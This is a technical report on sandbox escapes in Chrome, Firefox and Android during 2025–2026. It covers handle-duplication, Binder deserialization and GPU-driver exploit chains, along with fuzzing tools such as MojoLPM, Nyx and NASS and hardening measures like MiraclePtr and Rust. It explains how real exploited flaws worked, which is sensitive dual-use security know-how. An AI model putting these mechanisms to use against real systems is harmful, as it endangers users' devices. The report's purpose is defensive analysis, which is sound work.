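This case gives defenders a reason to compare old and new code whenever a team replaces a messaging system. The new code may perform the same functions but lack a safety check, and ordinary use won't reveal the omission because legitimate programs don't send −2.

Kaspersky traced the attackers' activity back to 2022 and found earlier victims in Russia and Belarus. It also found that the 2025 exploit, which escaped through messages, shared code with Dante, spyware made by the Italian company Memento Labs. Kaspersky concluded that the campaign had used the same tools. Memento Labs is the former Hacking Team, whose leaked 2015 Chrome exploit escaped through the kernel and prompted Forshaw to extend Win32k lockdown to plug-ins.

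### How Firefox's developers found the same flaw

On the day Chrome's fix appeared, Andrew McCreight opened a bug report at Mozilla to check whether Firefox had a similar problem. Google had published almost no details, but the source code change was public, and its summary mentioned handle values that Windows could misinterpret.

Firefox doesn't use ipcz, so Mozilla's developers couldn't copy Chrome's fix. They looked for code of their own that did the same job and found some in the function that accepts handles from other processes. According to Mozilla's *Investigate Windows Chromium pseudo handle issue*, they weren't sure exactly how the attack on Chrome worked, but a patch was easy to write and unlikely to break anything. They rated the flaw critical after one developer judged that an attacker could probably exploit it.

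Mozilla (2025) released its fix for CVE-2025-2857 on 27 March, two days after Google fixed the original flaw in Chrome. The Firefox flaw affected only Windows. Mozilla's advisory says that attackers were exploiting the Chrome flaw, but it doesn't report any attacks on Firefox.

The developers also searched for other places where the parent process copied a handle from a less privileged process. They worried that the parent might send the copied handle back, as Chrome had, or do something dangerous to the object itself, as if it belonged to the child. In at least one place, the code was safe because Windows would refuse a handle to the wrong type of object.

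Later tests showed that `DuplicateHandle` treats the two best-known pseudo handles differently when a program copies them from another process:

| Value received from the other process | What the copied handle refers to | Documented? |
|---|---|---|
| −1, "current process" | The process that sent it | Yes |
| −2, "current thread" | The thread that is making the copy | No |

The result for −1 gives the sender only access to itself, which it already has, but the result for −2 gives it an object it could not reach before. Mozilla asked Microsoft to change this behaviour in Windows to protect all programs. Microsoft replied that it planned to update the documentation, which Mozilla's developers took to mean that the behaviour would stay the same.

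Every Windows program that copies handles for less trusted processes therefore still has to do its own check. Kaspersky expects researchers to find similar flaws in other applications and in Windows system services.

### CVE-2025-4609: a second escape within a month

On 22 April 2025, four weeks after Chrome's update, a researcher known as Micky reported another way to escape the sandbox through ipcz on Windows. The first flaw had inspired the search, according to Cimpanu (2025) in *Researcher scores $250,000 for Chrome bug*. Google fixed the new flaw, CVE-2025-4609, in mid-May.

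MITRE's CVE entries for the two flaws, *CVE-2025-2783* (2025) and *CVE-2025-4609*, both attribute the problem to an "incorrect handle provided in unspecified circumstances in Mojo". Cimpanu describes the second attack as making Chrome duplicate its own parent process. That probably means Chrome copied a handle to the browser process, because `DuplicateHandle` copies handles. These short descriptions don't explain why Chrome provided the handle, so they don't show which check failed.

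Google paid $250,000 for the report, according to the reward panel's message to the researcher, Micky, quoted in Dexerto's *Google pays ethical hacker $250K for exposing security flaw in Google Chrome*. Kovacs's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000* reports that this is the maximum for a Chrome sandbox escape and requires a high-quality report that demonstrates the attack. Micky's demonstration worked 70–80% of the time. Google called the flaw a "very complex logic bug". The highest reward in any of Google's bug programs in 2024 was $110,000.

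The size of the reward partly reflects how hard such flaws are to find, but also the quality of the report and the damage an attacker could do. Micky also had a useful starting point, because the March fix had shown that handles in ipcz were a promising place to look, and Google's developers had been working on the same code.

In *Responding to an ITW Chrome Sandbox Escape (Twice!)*, Gough says that the Chrome team followed both fixes with further analysis and hardening. Attackers had been interested in the messaging layer before. In *What's in a Name?*, Brand discusses a Mojo flaw that already had an exploit in the wild when Chrome fixed it in late 2022. A flaw in the messaging layer can be more useful to an attacker than one in a single feature, because every renderer has to use that layer and developers can't switch it off.

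### CVE-2025-48543: a notification that corrupted Android's system server

On Android, a compromised renderer can sometimes escape the sandbox without going through Chrome's browser process. The attackers who used CVE-2025-48543 sent a Binder message from the renderer to `system_server`, which runs many of Android's most important services. Renderers are supposed to have almost no access to system services, but the attackers escaped through one path that was still open.

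Binder messages carry data in parcels. The sender turns an object, such as a notification, into bytes, and the receiver builds a matching object from them, a step called deserialization. Charrier and colleagues found that the attackers had hidden a second set of serialized data inside a notification. When `system_server` unpacked it, the Android Runtime, which runs Android's Java code, tried to create an object that should not exist.

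The object belonged to an abstract class, which in Java is a partial design that other classes build on. No object should be made directly from an abstract class, but the runtime made one and ended up using memory it had already released. The attackers could then run their own code inside `system_server`.

According to a note with Android's test for the flaw, the cause was that "we forgot to check if a class is instantiable", meaning whether objects can be created from it. Android's fix, *Throw an exception in JNI::NewObject for abstract classes*, makes the runtime check this and report an error if they can't.

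Android's developers apparently already had a similar check. The fix renames a function called `CheckInstantiableNonArray` in CheckJNI, an optional set of tests that developers mostly use for debugging, and adds the check to the code that always runs. As with Chrome's pseudo handles, somebody had foreseen the mistake, but the code that the attackers reached didn't include the check.

OSV's *CVE-2025-48543* (2025) lists Android 13 to 16 as affected and says that the attack needed no action from the user. In September 2025, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security relayed Google's warning of possible attacks using this flaw and the one in Linux's timers.

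The attackers went straight to `system_server` and got past the renderer's sandbox and the app sandbox in one step. A flaw in Chrome's browser process would have gained them less, because that process is still inside the app sandbox. The attackers still didn't control the kernel, but a system service can reach far more of a phone than any app can.

### Why unpacking messages keeps going wrong

Android had a very similar flaw in 2014. Java lets developers mark which classes a program may turn into bytes and rebuild. Horn (2014), in *Android Privilege Escalation*, reported that Android didn't check for this mark when it rebuilt an object. An attacker could therefore create objects of many classes that were never meant to be rebuilt, and choose the values inside them. Enginsight's *CVE-2014-7911* describes how an attacker could send such an object to a system service in a parcel and run code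 there. Android 5.0 added the missing check.

In both cases, the sender's data determined what type of object the receiver created. Creating or deleting an object can run code, so the attack may succeed before the service has processed the request. A notification service could correctly check whether an app may post notifications and still be vulnerable, because it has to unpack the message to determine what the app is requesting.

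The code that writes an object into a parcel and the code that reads it back must also agree exactly on the format. If the writer produces eight bytes for a value and the reader takes only four, the reader treats the last four as the start of the next value and reads everything after that from the wrong position. Android developers call this a parcel mismatch.

Mismatches are especially dangerous when a message passes through several processes. The first process can unpack a parcel, find nothing wrong and pack it again for the next one, which then reads different data that was never checked. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48535* (2025) describes Android code that was supposed to confirm that a screen was safe to open, but a parcel mismatch let an attacker open other screens.

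Android's developers have tried to limit the damage by leaving some values packed until a program needs them, a defence they call lazy bundles. If a process passes a value on without unpacking it, the value cannot change on the way. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32312* (2025) describes a way around this defence that again let modified data reach the next process. The public entries for this flaw, the parcel mismatch and CVE-2025-48543 all appeared on 4 September 2025.

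The 2025 fix stops the runtime from creating objects of abstract classes, but it leaves the path from the renderer to the unpacking code in place. Charrier and colleagues had seen attackers use N-days on the same route, and those were parcel mismatches, so defenders should treat the notification path as a lasting target.

Mojo avoids part of the problem because developers declare in advance which type of data each message contains, so a renderer can't choose an arbitrary class for the browser process to create. Chromium also asks developers to keep the code that unpacks and validates each type in one place. If the data fails validation, Mojo discards the message before the code that handles the request runs.

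The guide contrasts this with an older style of conversion that can't report failure. A function given an invalid web address might return an empty one, and the calling code can't tell whether the original address was invalid or empty. Every caller then has to remember to handle both cases.

### Logic errors, memory errors and safer languages

Whether a memory-safe language such as Rust or Java would have stopped an escape depends on what happened after the check failed:

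| Flaw | Check that failed | Type of error | Would a memory-safe language remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-26452, Android | Permission | Logic | No |
| CVE-2025-2783, Chrome | Valid values | Logic | No |
| CVE-2025-2857, Firefox | Valid values | Logic | No |
| CVE-2025-4609, Chrome | Unclear | Logic | No |
| CVE-2025-48535, Android | Valid values | Logic | No, the faulty code was already in Java |
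| CVE-2025-48543, Android | Valid values | Missing check that caused a memory error | Only if the runtime were memory-safe too |
| Brand's and Theori's Chrome flaws | Object still exists | Memory | Yes |
| CVE-2021-30528, Chrome on Android | Object still exists | Memory | Yes, if it covered both sides |

The pseudo-handle flaws are the clearest example of a problem that switching to a memory-safe language can't fix. A Rust program that passed −2 to `DuplicateHandle` would get the same dangerous handle, because Windows defines what the number means. Better types could help, because a developer can't easily forget the check if the program can store handles only in a wrapper that rejects pseudo handles. Chromium has such a wrapper in C++, so this protection doesn't require a memory-safe language.

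CVE-2025-48543 is harder to classify because the missing check was a logic error, but C++ code let an attacker use it to take control of the process. The data described Java objects, and Java's memory safety depends on its runtime, which on Android is largely written in C++. Once the runtime had created an impossible object, Java's guarantees no longer held. Rewriting the notification service in another memory-safe language would not have helped if it still relied on the same faulty function.

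A safe language helps a great deal in preventing the use of objects that no longer exist. The Rust compiler normally rejects code that could use a released object, and Java keeps an object in memory as long as anything refers to it. A privileged process might still act on an outdated object, such as one representing a permission the user has withdrawn. That would be a logic error, possibly a serious one, but the attacker couldn't replace the object's contents with their own data.

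Charrier and colleagues attribute roughly 35% of all zero-days in 2025 to memory errors, but that figure includes business software, where attackers often use other types of flaw. Of the five browser escapes, only CVE-2025-2783 was purely a logic error. Rewriting privileged code in memory-safe languages would therefore remove a large part of the current problem, if the rewrite included the graphics drivers and runtimes where the memory errors occurred.

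Gough expects that Chrome will one day have fixed all its memory errors and that "only logic bugs will remain". Security will then depend more on the design of each message. Chromium's guidance warns that an interface that withstands malicious data is hard to build even in a safe language, and requires a security review of the files that define Mojo messages.

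## Testing and hardening message handling

Fuzzing a browser usually means generating strange web pages and loding them. This rarely uncovers flaws like Chrome's pseudo-handle bug, because the renderer's own code creates the messages that go to the browser process. An uncompromised renderer sends valid values in the expected order, however strange the page is.

A page can influence some of a message's contents, such as a web address or the size of an image. To test the rest, a fuzzer has to imitate a compromised renderer. *Security for Agents*, Chromium's guide for AI tools that look for bugs in the browser, allows two ways to do this. The tester can use MojoJS, a test feature that lets a script call Mojo methods directly, or alter Chromium's source code, if the altered code runs only in the renderer.

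The guide also defines what counts as evidence of an escape. Usually the privileged process has to crash with a memory error reported by AddressSanitizer, a tool that checks memory accesses in a test build. A crash doesn't count if one of Chrome's own safety checks caused it. A fuzzer can detect memory errors automatically, but nothing crashes when a process carries out a request it should have refused, so fuzzing is much better at finding memory errors than logic errors.

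### Why the order of calls matters

Suppose a privileged process offers renderers a printing service with three calls. Open creates a print job, Close deletes it, and Status reports its progress. By mistake, the service keeps the job's address after Close, and Status still uses it.

| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| Open, Close, Status | Use-after-free |
| Open, Status, Close | Works normally |
| Close, Open, Status | Close is refused, the rest works |
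| Close, Status, Open | Close and Status are refused |
| Status, Open, Close | Status is refused, the rest works |
| Status, Close, Open | Status and Close are refused |

An uncompromised renderer never queries a job it has closed, so no web page triggers the bug. A tester who sends each of the three calls once has six orders to try. If calls can repeat, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 sequences, so a tester choosing at random needs 27 attempts on average to trigger the bug, and about 80 for a 95% chance.

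Real messages also carry values. If every call includes a job number from 1 to 4, and the numbers in all three calls have to match, the odds fall to 1 in 432. With 20 calls in the interface instead of three, they fall to 1 in 128,000. These odds apply only if the tester knows which calls exist. If a four-byte number identifies the call, a message of random bytes has about a 1 in 1.4 billion chance of matching one of the original three calls.

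Fuzzers that measure coverage, the code that an input causes to run, need fewer attempts. In this example, closing an open job runs the deletion code for the first time, so the fuzzer would keep "Open, Close" and try different calls after it. At three attempts per step, it would find the bug in about nine attempts instead of 27. Coverage doesn't help when the intermediate steps run only code that earlier inputs have already run.

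### Generating valid calls with MojoLPM

The definition files for Chrome's Mojo interfaces list each interface's calls and the type of each value. MojoLPM uses these files to build a fuzzer that generates sequences of correctly typed calls.

Chromium's *Getting started with MojoLPM* builds an example for CodeCacheHost, an interface for storing compiled web code. The developer has to do the following:

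1. List the actions a test may take, such as creating a CodeCacheHost, calling one of its methods or waiting for a thread to finish its work.
2. Set up an environment that resembles the browser process. All the tests share it, because starting threads is slow.
3. Write code that creates the object under test, with a process number and a website. The example offers only four choices of website, since the exact address probably doesn't matter.
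4. Run the fuzzer for a few hours and check which code it reached.

Most of this work is already done if the interface has ordinary unit tests, because the fuzzer can reuse their setup. CodeCacheHost had none.

The coverage check showed that one function had run about 53,600 times and stopped at its first line every time because the web address was invalid. The fuzzer had supplied the right type of value but never a usable one. Without the check, hours of fuzzing with no crashes would have looked like a good result. The developer then wrote a single test by hand with a valid address, and it reached the code that writes to the cache.

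Chromium publishes no count of the flaws MojoLPM has found. MojoLPM's main weakness is that someone has to choose each interface and build a test for it, and there is no simple way to list every interface the browser process offers to renderers. Because MojoLPM makes valid calls through Mojo's normal code, it would probably have missed the pseudo-handle flaw, which was in the messaging layer underneath.

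### Altering real messages in Firefox

Mozilla also began by testing individual parts of Firefox's message code in isolation. Mozilla's *Effectively Fuzzing the IPC Layer in Firefox* (2021) reports that the fuzzer found some security bugs this way but even more false alarms, mostly crashes caused by missing setup steps. This happened because the code that receives messages in the parent process depends heavily on the rest of the browser.

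Mozilla therefore decided to test the whole browser, but restarting Firefox after every crash was too slow. Without a restart, each test would inherit whatever the previous ones had left behind, and developers would struggle to reproduce a crash. Snapshot fuzzing solves both problems by saving the state of a machine and restoring it after each test. Mozilla's *IPC Fuzzing with Snapshots* (2024) describes the simplest version:

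1. Firefox runs one of its ordinary automated tests inside a virtual machine.
2. Added code in the parent process inspects incoming messages and lets most of them through.
3. When a message of the chosen type arrives, a tool called Nyx saves the state of the whole virtual machine, including every Firefox process.
4. The fuzzer replaces the message's contents with generated data, and the parent process handles it.
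5. When the parent process finishes or crashes, Nyx restores the saved state and the fuzzer tries different data.

The tests supply realistic messages, so nobody has to simulate the parent process. Mozilla still had to write the code that connects Firefox to the fuzzer. It also needed its own way to measure coverage, because restoring the machine erases any record kept inside it.

The method found a vulnerability in the handling of ShowEvent, a message in Firefox's accessibility code. ShowEvent carries a list of complex objects, so changing a single message can test a lot of code. *Nyx-Net* (2022), which tested Firefox's messages along with servers and games, reported up to 300 times as many tests per second as earlier methods and up to 70% more coverage. Those are the best results across all its targets, so the gain for Firefox may be smaller. *Snapshots for IPC Fuzzing* (Holler, 2024) reported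 that Mozilla was running several of these fuzzers in production and had fixed "a number of potential problems", but it didn't give a total.

A fuzzer that changes one message can expose some flaws that depend on message order, but only if the ordinary test already performs the other steps. In the printing example, a test might open jobs 1 and 2, close job 1 and ask for the status of job 2. The fuzzer would trigger the bug by changing the last number to 1. If no test closed a job before asking about another, the fuzzer would miss the bug. Mozilla has other fuzzers that go beyond single messages, but some parts of Firefox's message system become reachable only after several exchanges.

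The fuzzer can also miss a bug when the parent process passes work to another thread, because it may restore the virtual machine before that thread reaches the bug. The virtual machine usually runs Linux, where fuzzing couldn't have found Firefox's own pseudo-handle flaw because the flaw didn't exist there.

In May 2026, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* still described sandbox escapes as "notoriously difficult to find with fuzzing" and said AI analysis covered this code much more fully. One flaw it lists let a compromised content process choose a wallpaper image for the parent process to decode. A valid image would decode without error, so a fuzzer would report nothing. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes fuzzing as especially effective for finding bugs that involve distant parts of the code or combinations of seemingly unrelated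 operations. Both claims can be true because fuzzing finds such combinations only when its setup can produce them.

### Testing Android services without their source code

Phone makers add many of their own system services to Android, and often publish neither the source code nor the interface definitions. *NASS* (Mao, Busch and Payer, 2025) examined five phones from different manufacturers and found 528 services written in C++, 316 of them entirely proprietary.

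The NASS tool works out each interface by monitoring how the service unpacks Binder messages. It tries every possible call number and notes which ones run new code. For each call it finds, it sends random data and records which of Android's standard unpacking functions the service uses. If the service tries to read a list of strings, NASS supplies a valid list and tries again. If the service then tries to read a number, NASS adds one, and it repeats this process until the message contains everything the service needs. NASS can then fuzz the values while keeping their types correct.

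Mao and colleagues checked this method on 14 open-source services, whose interfaces they could read. NASS recovered the correct arguments for 242 of 276 calls (88%). The messages they recorded during 60 hours of Android's compatibility tests covered only 148 of those calls (53%). A fuzzer that relies on recorded traffic would therefore have missed nearly half of the calls, which may well be the least tested.

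On the five phones, NASS caused 2,590 crashes. Of these, 2,029 were reproducible, and they came from 72 different bugs. Sixty of the bugs only made a service crash. The other 12 corrupted memory or read it out of bounds, and an attacker might have been able to exploit them. Seven of the 12 were on Google's Pixel 9, and Google rated five of those as high severity.

One of the Pixel bugs, CVE-2024-47040, closely resembles the printing example. A service that communicates with the SIM card kept a list of requests, each identified by a token the sender chose. When the service finished a request, it deleted the first one in the list with a matching token. NASS sent two requests with the same token, and the service deleted one it was still using. Each request was valid by itself, so checking the requests separately would not have revealed the problem. Google fixed the flaw in November 2024.

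Tools that use source code can find bugs that NASS misses. Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *FANS*, had already found 30 vulnerabilities in Android 9 with a fuzzer that extracts interfaces from the source. When Mao and colleagues ran both tools on the same 14 services, FANS found 25 bugs and NASS found 19, nine of which FANS missed. Without information about the interfaces, NASS found only eight. FANS did better on services that need realistic values because it could use the names of arguments, which are missing from the compiled code that NASS works on. For example, FANS would give an argument called "file" the path of a real file.

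NASS also needs administrator access to the phone, so someone has to check whether an ordinary app could reach each faulty service it finds. Its monitoring makes each test about 30 times slower. It can't automatically find interfaces that a program has to obtain through another interface, and it doesn't follow work passed to other threads. It has no equivalent of AddressSanitizer, so it can miss memory errors that don't cause a crash.

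### MiraclePtr: making a use-after-free harmless

Testing can remove only the bugs it finds, but MiraclePtr, a change to Chrome's C++ code, makes many use-after-free bugs unexploitable even if nobody knows about them. Google (2022) explains that these bugs are rarely one programmer's mistake. They usually arise when someone makes a reasonable assumption about how long an object will exist and a later change elsewhere in the code makes it false.

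MiraclePtr replaces ordinary pointers with a type that keeps count of how many such pointers refer to each block of memory. If the program releases a block while its count is above zero, Chrome fills the block with a fixed pattern and quarantines it, so the memory can't be reused until the last of these pointers is gone. In the printing example, Status would read that pattern where the job used to be. The browser process would probably crash, but the attacker couldn't put their own data in that memory.

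Google's developers converted more than 15,000 pointers to use MiraclePtr and turned it on for the browser process in Chrome 102 on Windows and Android. They later extended it to more platforms and processes. By January 2024, they had received 168 reports of use-after-frees outside the renderer on platforms with MiraclePtr, and Google (2024) found that it protected against 57% of them, or about 96. At first, MiraclePtr covered only pointers stored inside objects. The developers later extended it to certain pointers that Chrome saves for later function calls, which accounted for 39 of the 96. Without that extension, it would have protected against about 34% of the reported bugs.

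The 57% is a share of reported bugs, not of attacks that MiraclePtr stopped. About 72 of the 168 bugs were still potentially exploitable, some because they involved other companies' libraries or types of pointer that MiraclePtr didn't cover. ALT Linux's *Errata ALT-PU-2026-8548-2* (2026) lists later use-after-frees in Chrome's password and performance-management code that could let a compromised renderer escape the sandbox.

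Google published these costs:

| Cost | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra memory in the browser process, desktop | 4.5–6.5% (Windows) | 5.5–8% |
| Extra memory in the browser process, Android | 3.5–5% | About 2% |
| Extra memory across all processes | Not given | 1–3% |
| Increase in competition for the browser's main thread | About 7% on Windows, 6% on Android | 10%, in the worst 1% of cases |

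The counts take up most of the extra memory. Each is only four bytes, but Chrome allocates memory in fixed sizes, so those four bytes can push a 4,096-byte request into a 5,120-byte block. Quarantined memory was about 0.01% of what the browser process used in the 2022 tests. Page loading was not measurably slower in the 2024 tests.

MiraclePtr has also helped developers find bugs, because the pattern makes its crashes easy to recognize. By investigating these crashes, developers found five of six critical vulnerabilities that Google identified in the standard version of Chrome in 2023. They had earlier found CVE-2022-3038 the same way and fixed it in Chrome 105. Months later, Google's Threat Analysis Group caught attackers exploiting it in a different Chromium-based browser that hadn't yet included the fix.

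Google has gradually come to rely on MiraclePtr's protection. In 2022 it ignored MiraclePtr when rating a bug, but by 2024 it was lowering the severity of protected bugs by one level. Under its current guide for AI tools, a protected use-after-free isn't a security bug. A fall in reported use-after-frees may therefore partly reflect the change in what Google counts as a security bug.

Chrome's developers are also replacing code that handles a pointer and a length separately with a type that combines them and checks every access. If a message causes the browser process to try to read past the end of a block of memory handled this way, the process crashes immediately. By July 2026, 97% of Chrome's own C++ code compiled without warnings about unsafe buffers. However, Google expects runtime checks like these to bring diminishing returns within a few years, because they add more overhead than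 compile-time guarantees.

### Rust in Chrome's browser process

Chrome's developers are rewriting the browser's access-checking component, ChildProcessSecurityPolicy, in Rust. When a renderer requests a file upload, for instance, the browser process should use this component to check whether that renderer may read the file. Most of the protection between websites also depends on its checks, so an attacker who corrupted its memory could remove many restrictions at once.

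The work began in late 2025, according to *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026). By April 2026, Chrome's developers were testing the first parts in Canary, Chrome's earliest test version. In the code published by Chromium (2026), the Rust version handled only general rules about types of address, such as which types any renderer may request. It did not yet handle the records of what each individual process may access. The developers forbid Rust's "unsafe" mode, which turns off some of the compiler's guarantees, everywhere in this code except the small section that connects to C++.

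Rust can't ensure that the rules themselves are right. Bawa reported that the developers dealt with a related logic problem while preparing the move. The component sometimes failed a check because it lacked the information it needed, and they eliminated almost all of these cases. If uncompromised renderers are sometimes refused, the browser process can't safely treat a refused request as evidence of an attack.

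Developers can now also write a complete Mojo service in Rust. Loehr (2026) announced in *You can now use Mojo to communicate with Rust code!* that Rust code could exchange messages with C++, Java and JavaScript, and provided an example service that runs in the browser process. Such a service satisfies the Rule of Two without a sandbox, so it avoids the overhead of a separate sandboxed process.

The new code replaces only part of Mojo. Chromium's *Mojo Rust Bindings* explains that the bindings' lowest layer calls Mojo's existing C interface, so a service written in Rust still depends on the older code that carries the messages. A flaw there, like the two handle flaws of 2025, could affect that service too. Chrome's announcements give no measurements of how much these Rust projects reduce escapes, and most of the work is too new to judge. The main drawback is the developer time required, which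 Google hopes to reduce by providing ready-made Rust versions of Chromium's basic tools.

### Offering less to the sandboxed process

Messages are safest when the privileged process doesn't accept them. Developers can narrow an interface by removing calls, limiting the values each call accepts, or letting fewer processes use it.

Clear definitions help with all three. In 2021, Mozilla was replacing an old Firefox message system called Message Manager, which had no list of its calls and no fixed types for their contents. Both gaps make an interface hard to review and fuzz. NASS correctly recovered every call in the six of the 14 open-source services whose unpacking code Android's tools had generated from a definition. Its failures were all in services with handwritten code, where developers had often mixed unpacking with other work. Reviewers may well find that code harder to follow too.

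Chrome's developers have also removed some internal boundaries. At the end of 2025 they replaced several C++ parsers, which ran in separate processes, with memory-safe parsers. If a memory-safe parser can run in the privileged process that needs its results, that process no longer has to exchange messages with a sandboxed one to get them.

Firefox provides the best evidence that a design change can close a whole route of escape. Its parent process runs some JavaScript, in which many objects share a template called a prototype. Changing a prototype changes the behavior of every object based on it. Over several years, researchers reported sandbox escapes that worked by altering these prototypes. Mozilla stopped fixing the escapes one at a time and made the prototypes unchangeable by default. When Mozilla later used AI models to look for escapes, it found in the logs that the models had tried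 this route many times and that the frozen prototypes had blocked them.

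## Escapes through the graphics stack and how it is being hardened

Mozilla could freeze Firefox's prototypes because web pages didn't need to change them. Graphics commands are harder to remove, since any page may draw in 3D and its commands must reach the graphics chip. On most devices, they pass through code from at least two companies. Attackers used this path in three of the five browser escapes recorded in 2025. Half of the serious potential escape bugs that Google fixed in Chrome 151 were in graphics code.

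### What each layer trusts

Suppose a page uses WebGL to load the corner points of a 3D model. Its script creates a buffer, a block of memory for the graphics chip to read, and fills it with the points' coordinates. The renderer turns these calls into commands and writes them to the memory it shares with the GPU process.

The GPU process must treat everything in the shared memory as untrusted, because a compromised renderer can write any command and can also change a command while the GPU process is reading it. According to tiszka and colleagues, the second attack plagued the WebGL code. The GPU process would check a number in the shared memory and then read it again, by which time the renderer could have replaced it. WebGPU's developers avoided this problem by copying all the data before using it, but they made other mistakes, such as accepting positions and sizes from the renderer without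 validating them.

ANGLE then checks each WebGL command against the rules of OpenGL ES, the graphics standard behind WebGL. Dawn does the same for WebGPU. Both must track which buffers exist, how big they are and what unfinished work still needs them. The user-mode driver relies heavily on these checks. It converts the approved calls into instructions for one family of chips and submits them to the kernel driver to run.

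An attacker who controls the GPU process can skip the other layers and send commands directly to the kernel driver, so the driver can't rely on checks in those layers. On Android, any app can do the same. A talk at the security conference Black Hat traced this path on phones with Qualcomm's Adreno graphics chips. An unprivileged app opens the driver's device file, and the driver manages the memory that the app shares with the chip.

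| Layer | Who writes it | What it relies on | What an attacker gains there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renderer | Chromium's developers | Its own parsing of hostile pages | The ability to send any command to the GPU process |
| ANGLE and Dawn | Google, as open source | Their own records of buffers and unfinished work | Control of the GPU process |
| User-mode driver | The chip vendor, usually closed source | The checks in ANGLE or Dawn | Control of the GPU process |
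| Kernel driver | The chip vendor | Its own checks on each command | Control of the whole device |

ANGLE, Dawn and the user-mode driver all run in the GPU process, so a flaw in Qualcomm's driver library can be as useful to an attacker as one in Google's code. On Android, such a flaw gives the attacker everything Chrome can access.

A page's shaders go through two compilers in the GPU process. First, Google's compiler (ANGLE's for WebGL, Tint for WebGPU) translates the shader into an intermediate form and restricts what the shader can do. The vendor's driver then compiles the result for its own chip. tiszka and colleagues describe the vendors' compilers as complex, closed source and constantly gaining new optimizations, which makes it hard for Google to know what they will do with a shader its own compiler has approved.

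The graphics chip also runs microcode, low-level software that interprets the commands the chip receives. Security Boulevard's *Qualcomm Fixes Three Adreno GPU Flaws Abused in Android Attacks* (2025) describes three exploited Adreno flaws, two of which were in the microcode. In these two, CVE-2025-21479 and CVE-2025-21480, the microcode ran commands that it should not have authorized, which could corrupt memory.

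### The Adreno chain: CVE-2025-27038

Charrier and colleagues saw attackers use two complete chains through Android graphics drivers.

| Step | Phones with Qualcomm Adreno chips | Phones with Arm Mali chips |
|---|---|---|
| Take over the renderer | CVE-2024-0519 | CVE-2025-5419 |
| Renderer to GPU process | CVE-2025-27038, user-mode driver | CVE-2025-6558, user-mode driver |
| GPU process to kernel | CVE-2023-33106, Adreno kernel driver | CVE-2025-38352, Linux CPU timers |
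| Who fixed the graphics step | Qualcomm, in its driver | Google, in ANGLE |

The third Adreno flaw Security Boulevard described was CVE-2025-27038, a use-after-free involving fences. A fence is a marker that a program places among its graphics commands to learn when the chip has finished everything before it. After a certain series of WebGL commands, a request for a fence made Qualcomm's user-mode driver use memory it had already released. The attackers could then run code in Chrome's GPU process.

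Qualcomm fixed the driver in June 2025. The official description, in Tenable's *CVE-2025-27038*, says only that memory became corrupted during rendering in Chrome. It doesn't explain why the driver released the memory too early or what Qualcomm changed.

The kernel step is easier to follow because the driver's source code is public. A program can ask the Adreno kernel driver to hold back a job until certain events, called sync points, have happened. The driver allows up to 32 sync points per job and uses a row of 32 bits to record which are still pending. Lecigne explains in *CVE-2023-33106* that one command never checked how many sync points the program had requested, so a program could request more than 32 and make the driver set bits past the end of the row, in whatever kernel memory came next. Qualcomm's fix rejects any request with more than 32 sync points before doing anything else.

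Lecigne thinks a code review or a fuzzer could have found the flaw. He suggests reviewing every new Adreno command and replacing the function that sets a bit with one that takes the number of bits into account. A developer could then forget the bounds check without exposing kernel memory.

He also expected memory tagging to stop the exploit, which is plausible for this flaw, but tagging doesn't protect graphics drivers in general. GitHub's *Bypassing MTE with CVE-2025-0072* describes how a researcher ran code in the kernel through Arm's Mali driver with tagging turned on. The same researcher had already done this with an earlier Mali flaw, CVE-2023-6241. Graphics drivers help decide which physical memory a program may use. If a driver lets a program keep access to memory that the kernel has since reused, the program can change that memory without the kernel ever following a pointer with the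 wrong tag.

### The Mali chain: CVE-2025-6558

The Mali flaw involved transform feedback, an OpenGL ES feature that saves the points the graphics chip calculates in a buffer for reuse. A web page could give that buffer new storage while the chip was still supposed to be recording into it. ANGLE passed the request on, and Arm's user-mode driver then wrote outside the buffer's memory. Presumably the driver was still using the old storage's address or size.

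Lecigne and Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group reported the flaw on 23 June 2025, and Google released its fix 22 days later, according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-6558*. ANGLE now prevents the storage from being replaced while transform feedback is active.

The official description, reproduced in Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-6558* (2025), doesn't list a compromised renderer as a requirement for the attack. The attackers compromised the renderer anyway, using CVE-2025-5419. Controlling it may have helped them arrange memory or make the exploit more reliable, but Charrier and colleagues don't explain why the attackers needed it.

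The attackers used the flaw in Linux's CPU timers for the last step, although the GPU process can also reach Mali's kernel driver. The timer code is part of Linux itself, so they might have been able to reuse this step on phones with other graphics chips and replace only the middle of the chain.

### A wrong buffer size on Apple devices: CVE-2025-14174

In CVE-2025-14174, the bad request came from ANGLE itself, which was supposed to catch the one in the Mali chain. When a page loads an image for the surface of a 3D object, ANGLE passes the image to the graphics system in a buffer. On Apple devices, ANGLE's code for Metal, Apple's graphics interface, gave the wrong size for this buffer. Apple's user-mode driver relied on that size and accessed memory outside the buffer.

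Safari's engine, WebKit, also contains ANGLE, so Google and Apple both had to release fixes. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about Google and Apple’s emergency zero-day patches* reports that Google first fixed the flaw without giving details, and that it credited Apple's security engineers and its own Threat Analysis Group with the discovery. Edge and Vivaldi, which also use Chromium, needed updates as well. Because these browsers share ANGLE, a good check in the library protects all of them, but a mistake in it exposes each browser until that browser is updated.

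Apple patched two flaws at once and described one fix as improved memory management and the other as improved validation. ITPro says the memory management fix was for CVE-2025-14174. But that flaw involved a wrong buffer size, which fits improved validation much better, so the article probably swapped the two descriptions.

This was the flaw that DarkSword's users exploited to get out of Safari's renderer.

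### The Dawn flaw of 2026: CVE-2026-5281

Much less is public about CVE-2026-5281, the use-after-free in Dawn that Google fixed in Chrome 146 around the start of April 2026. stack.watch's *Use After Free in Dawn* (2026) notes that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists it among flaws known to have been exploited. Edge, Brave and Vivaldi were also vulnerable, according to *Chrome Dawn Use-After-Free Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory from the Western Australian government's WASOC.

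The official description, in Tenable's *CVE-2026-5281*, doesn't state which process the attacker's code would run in. The attacker must already have compromised the renderer and would gain nothing by running code there again, so to be useful, the attack must give control of the GPU process.

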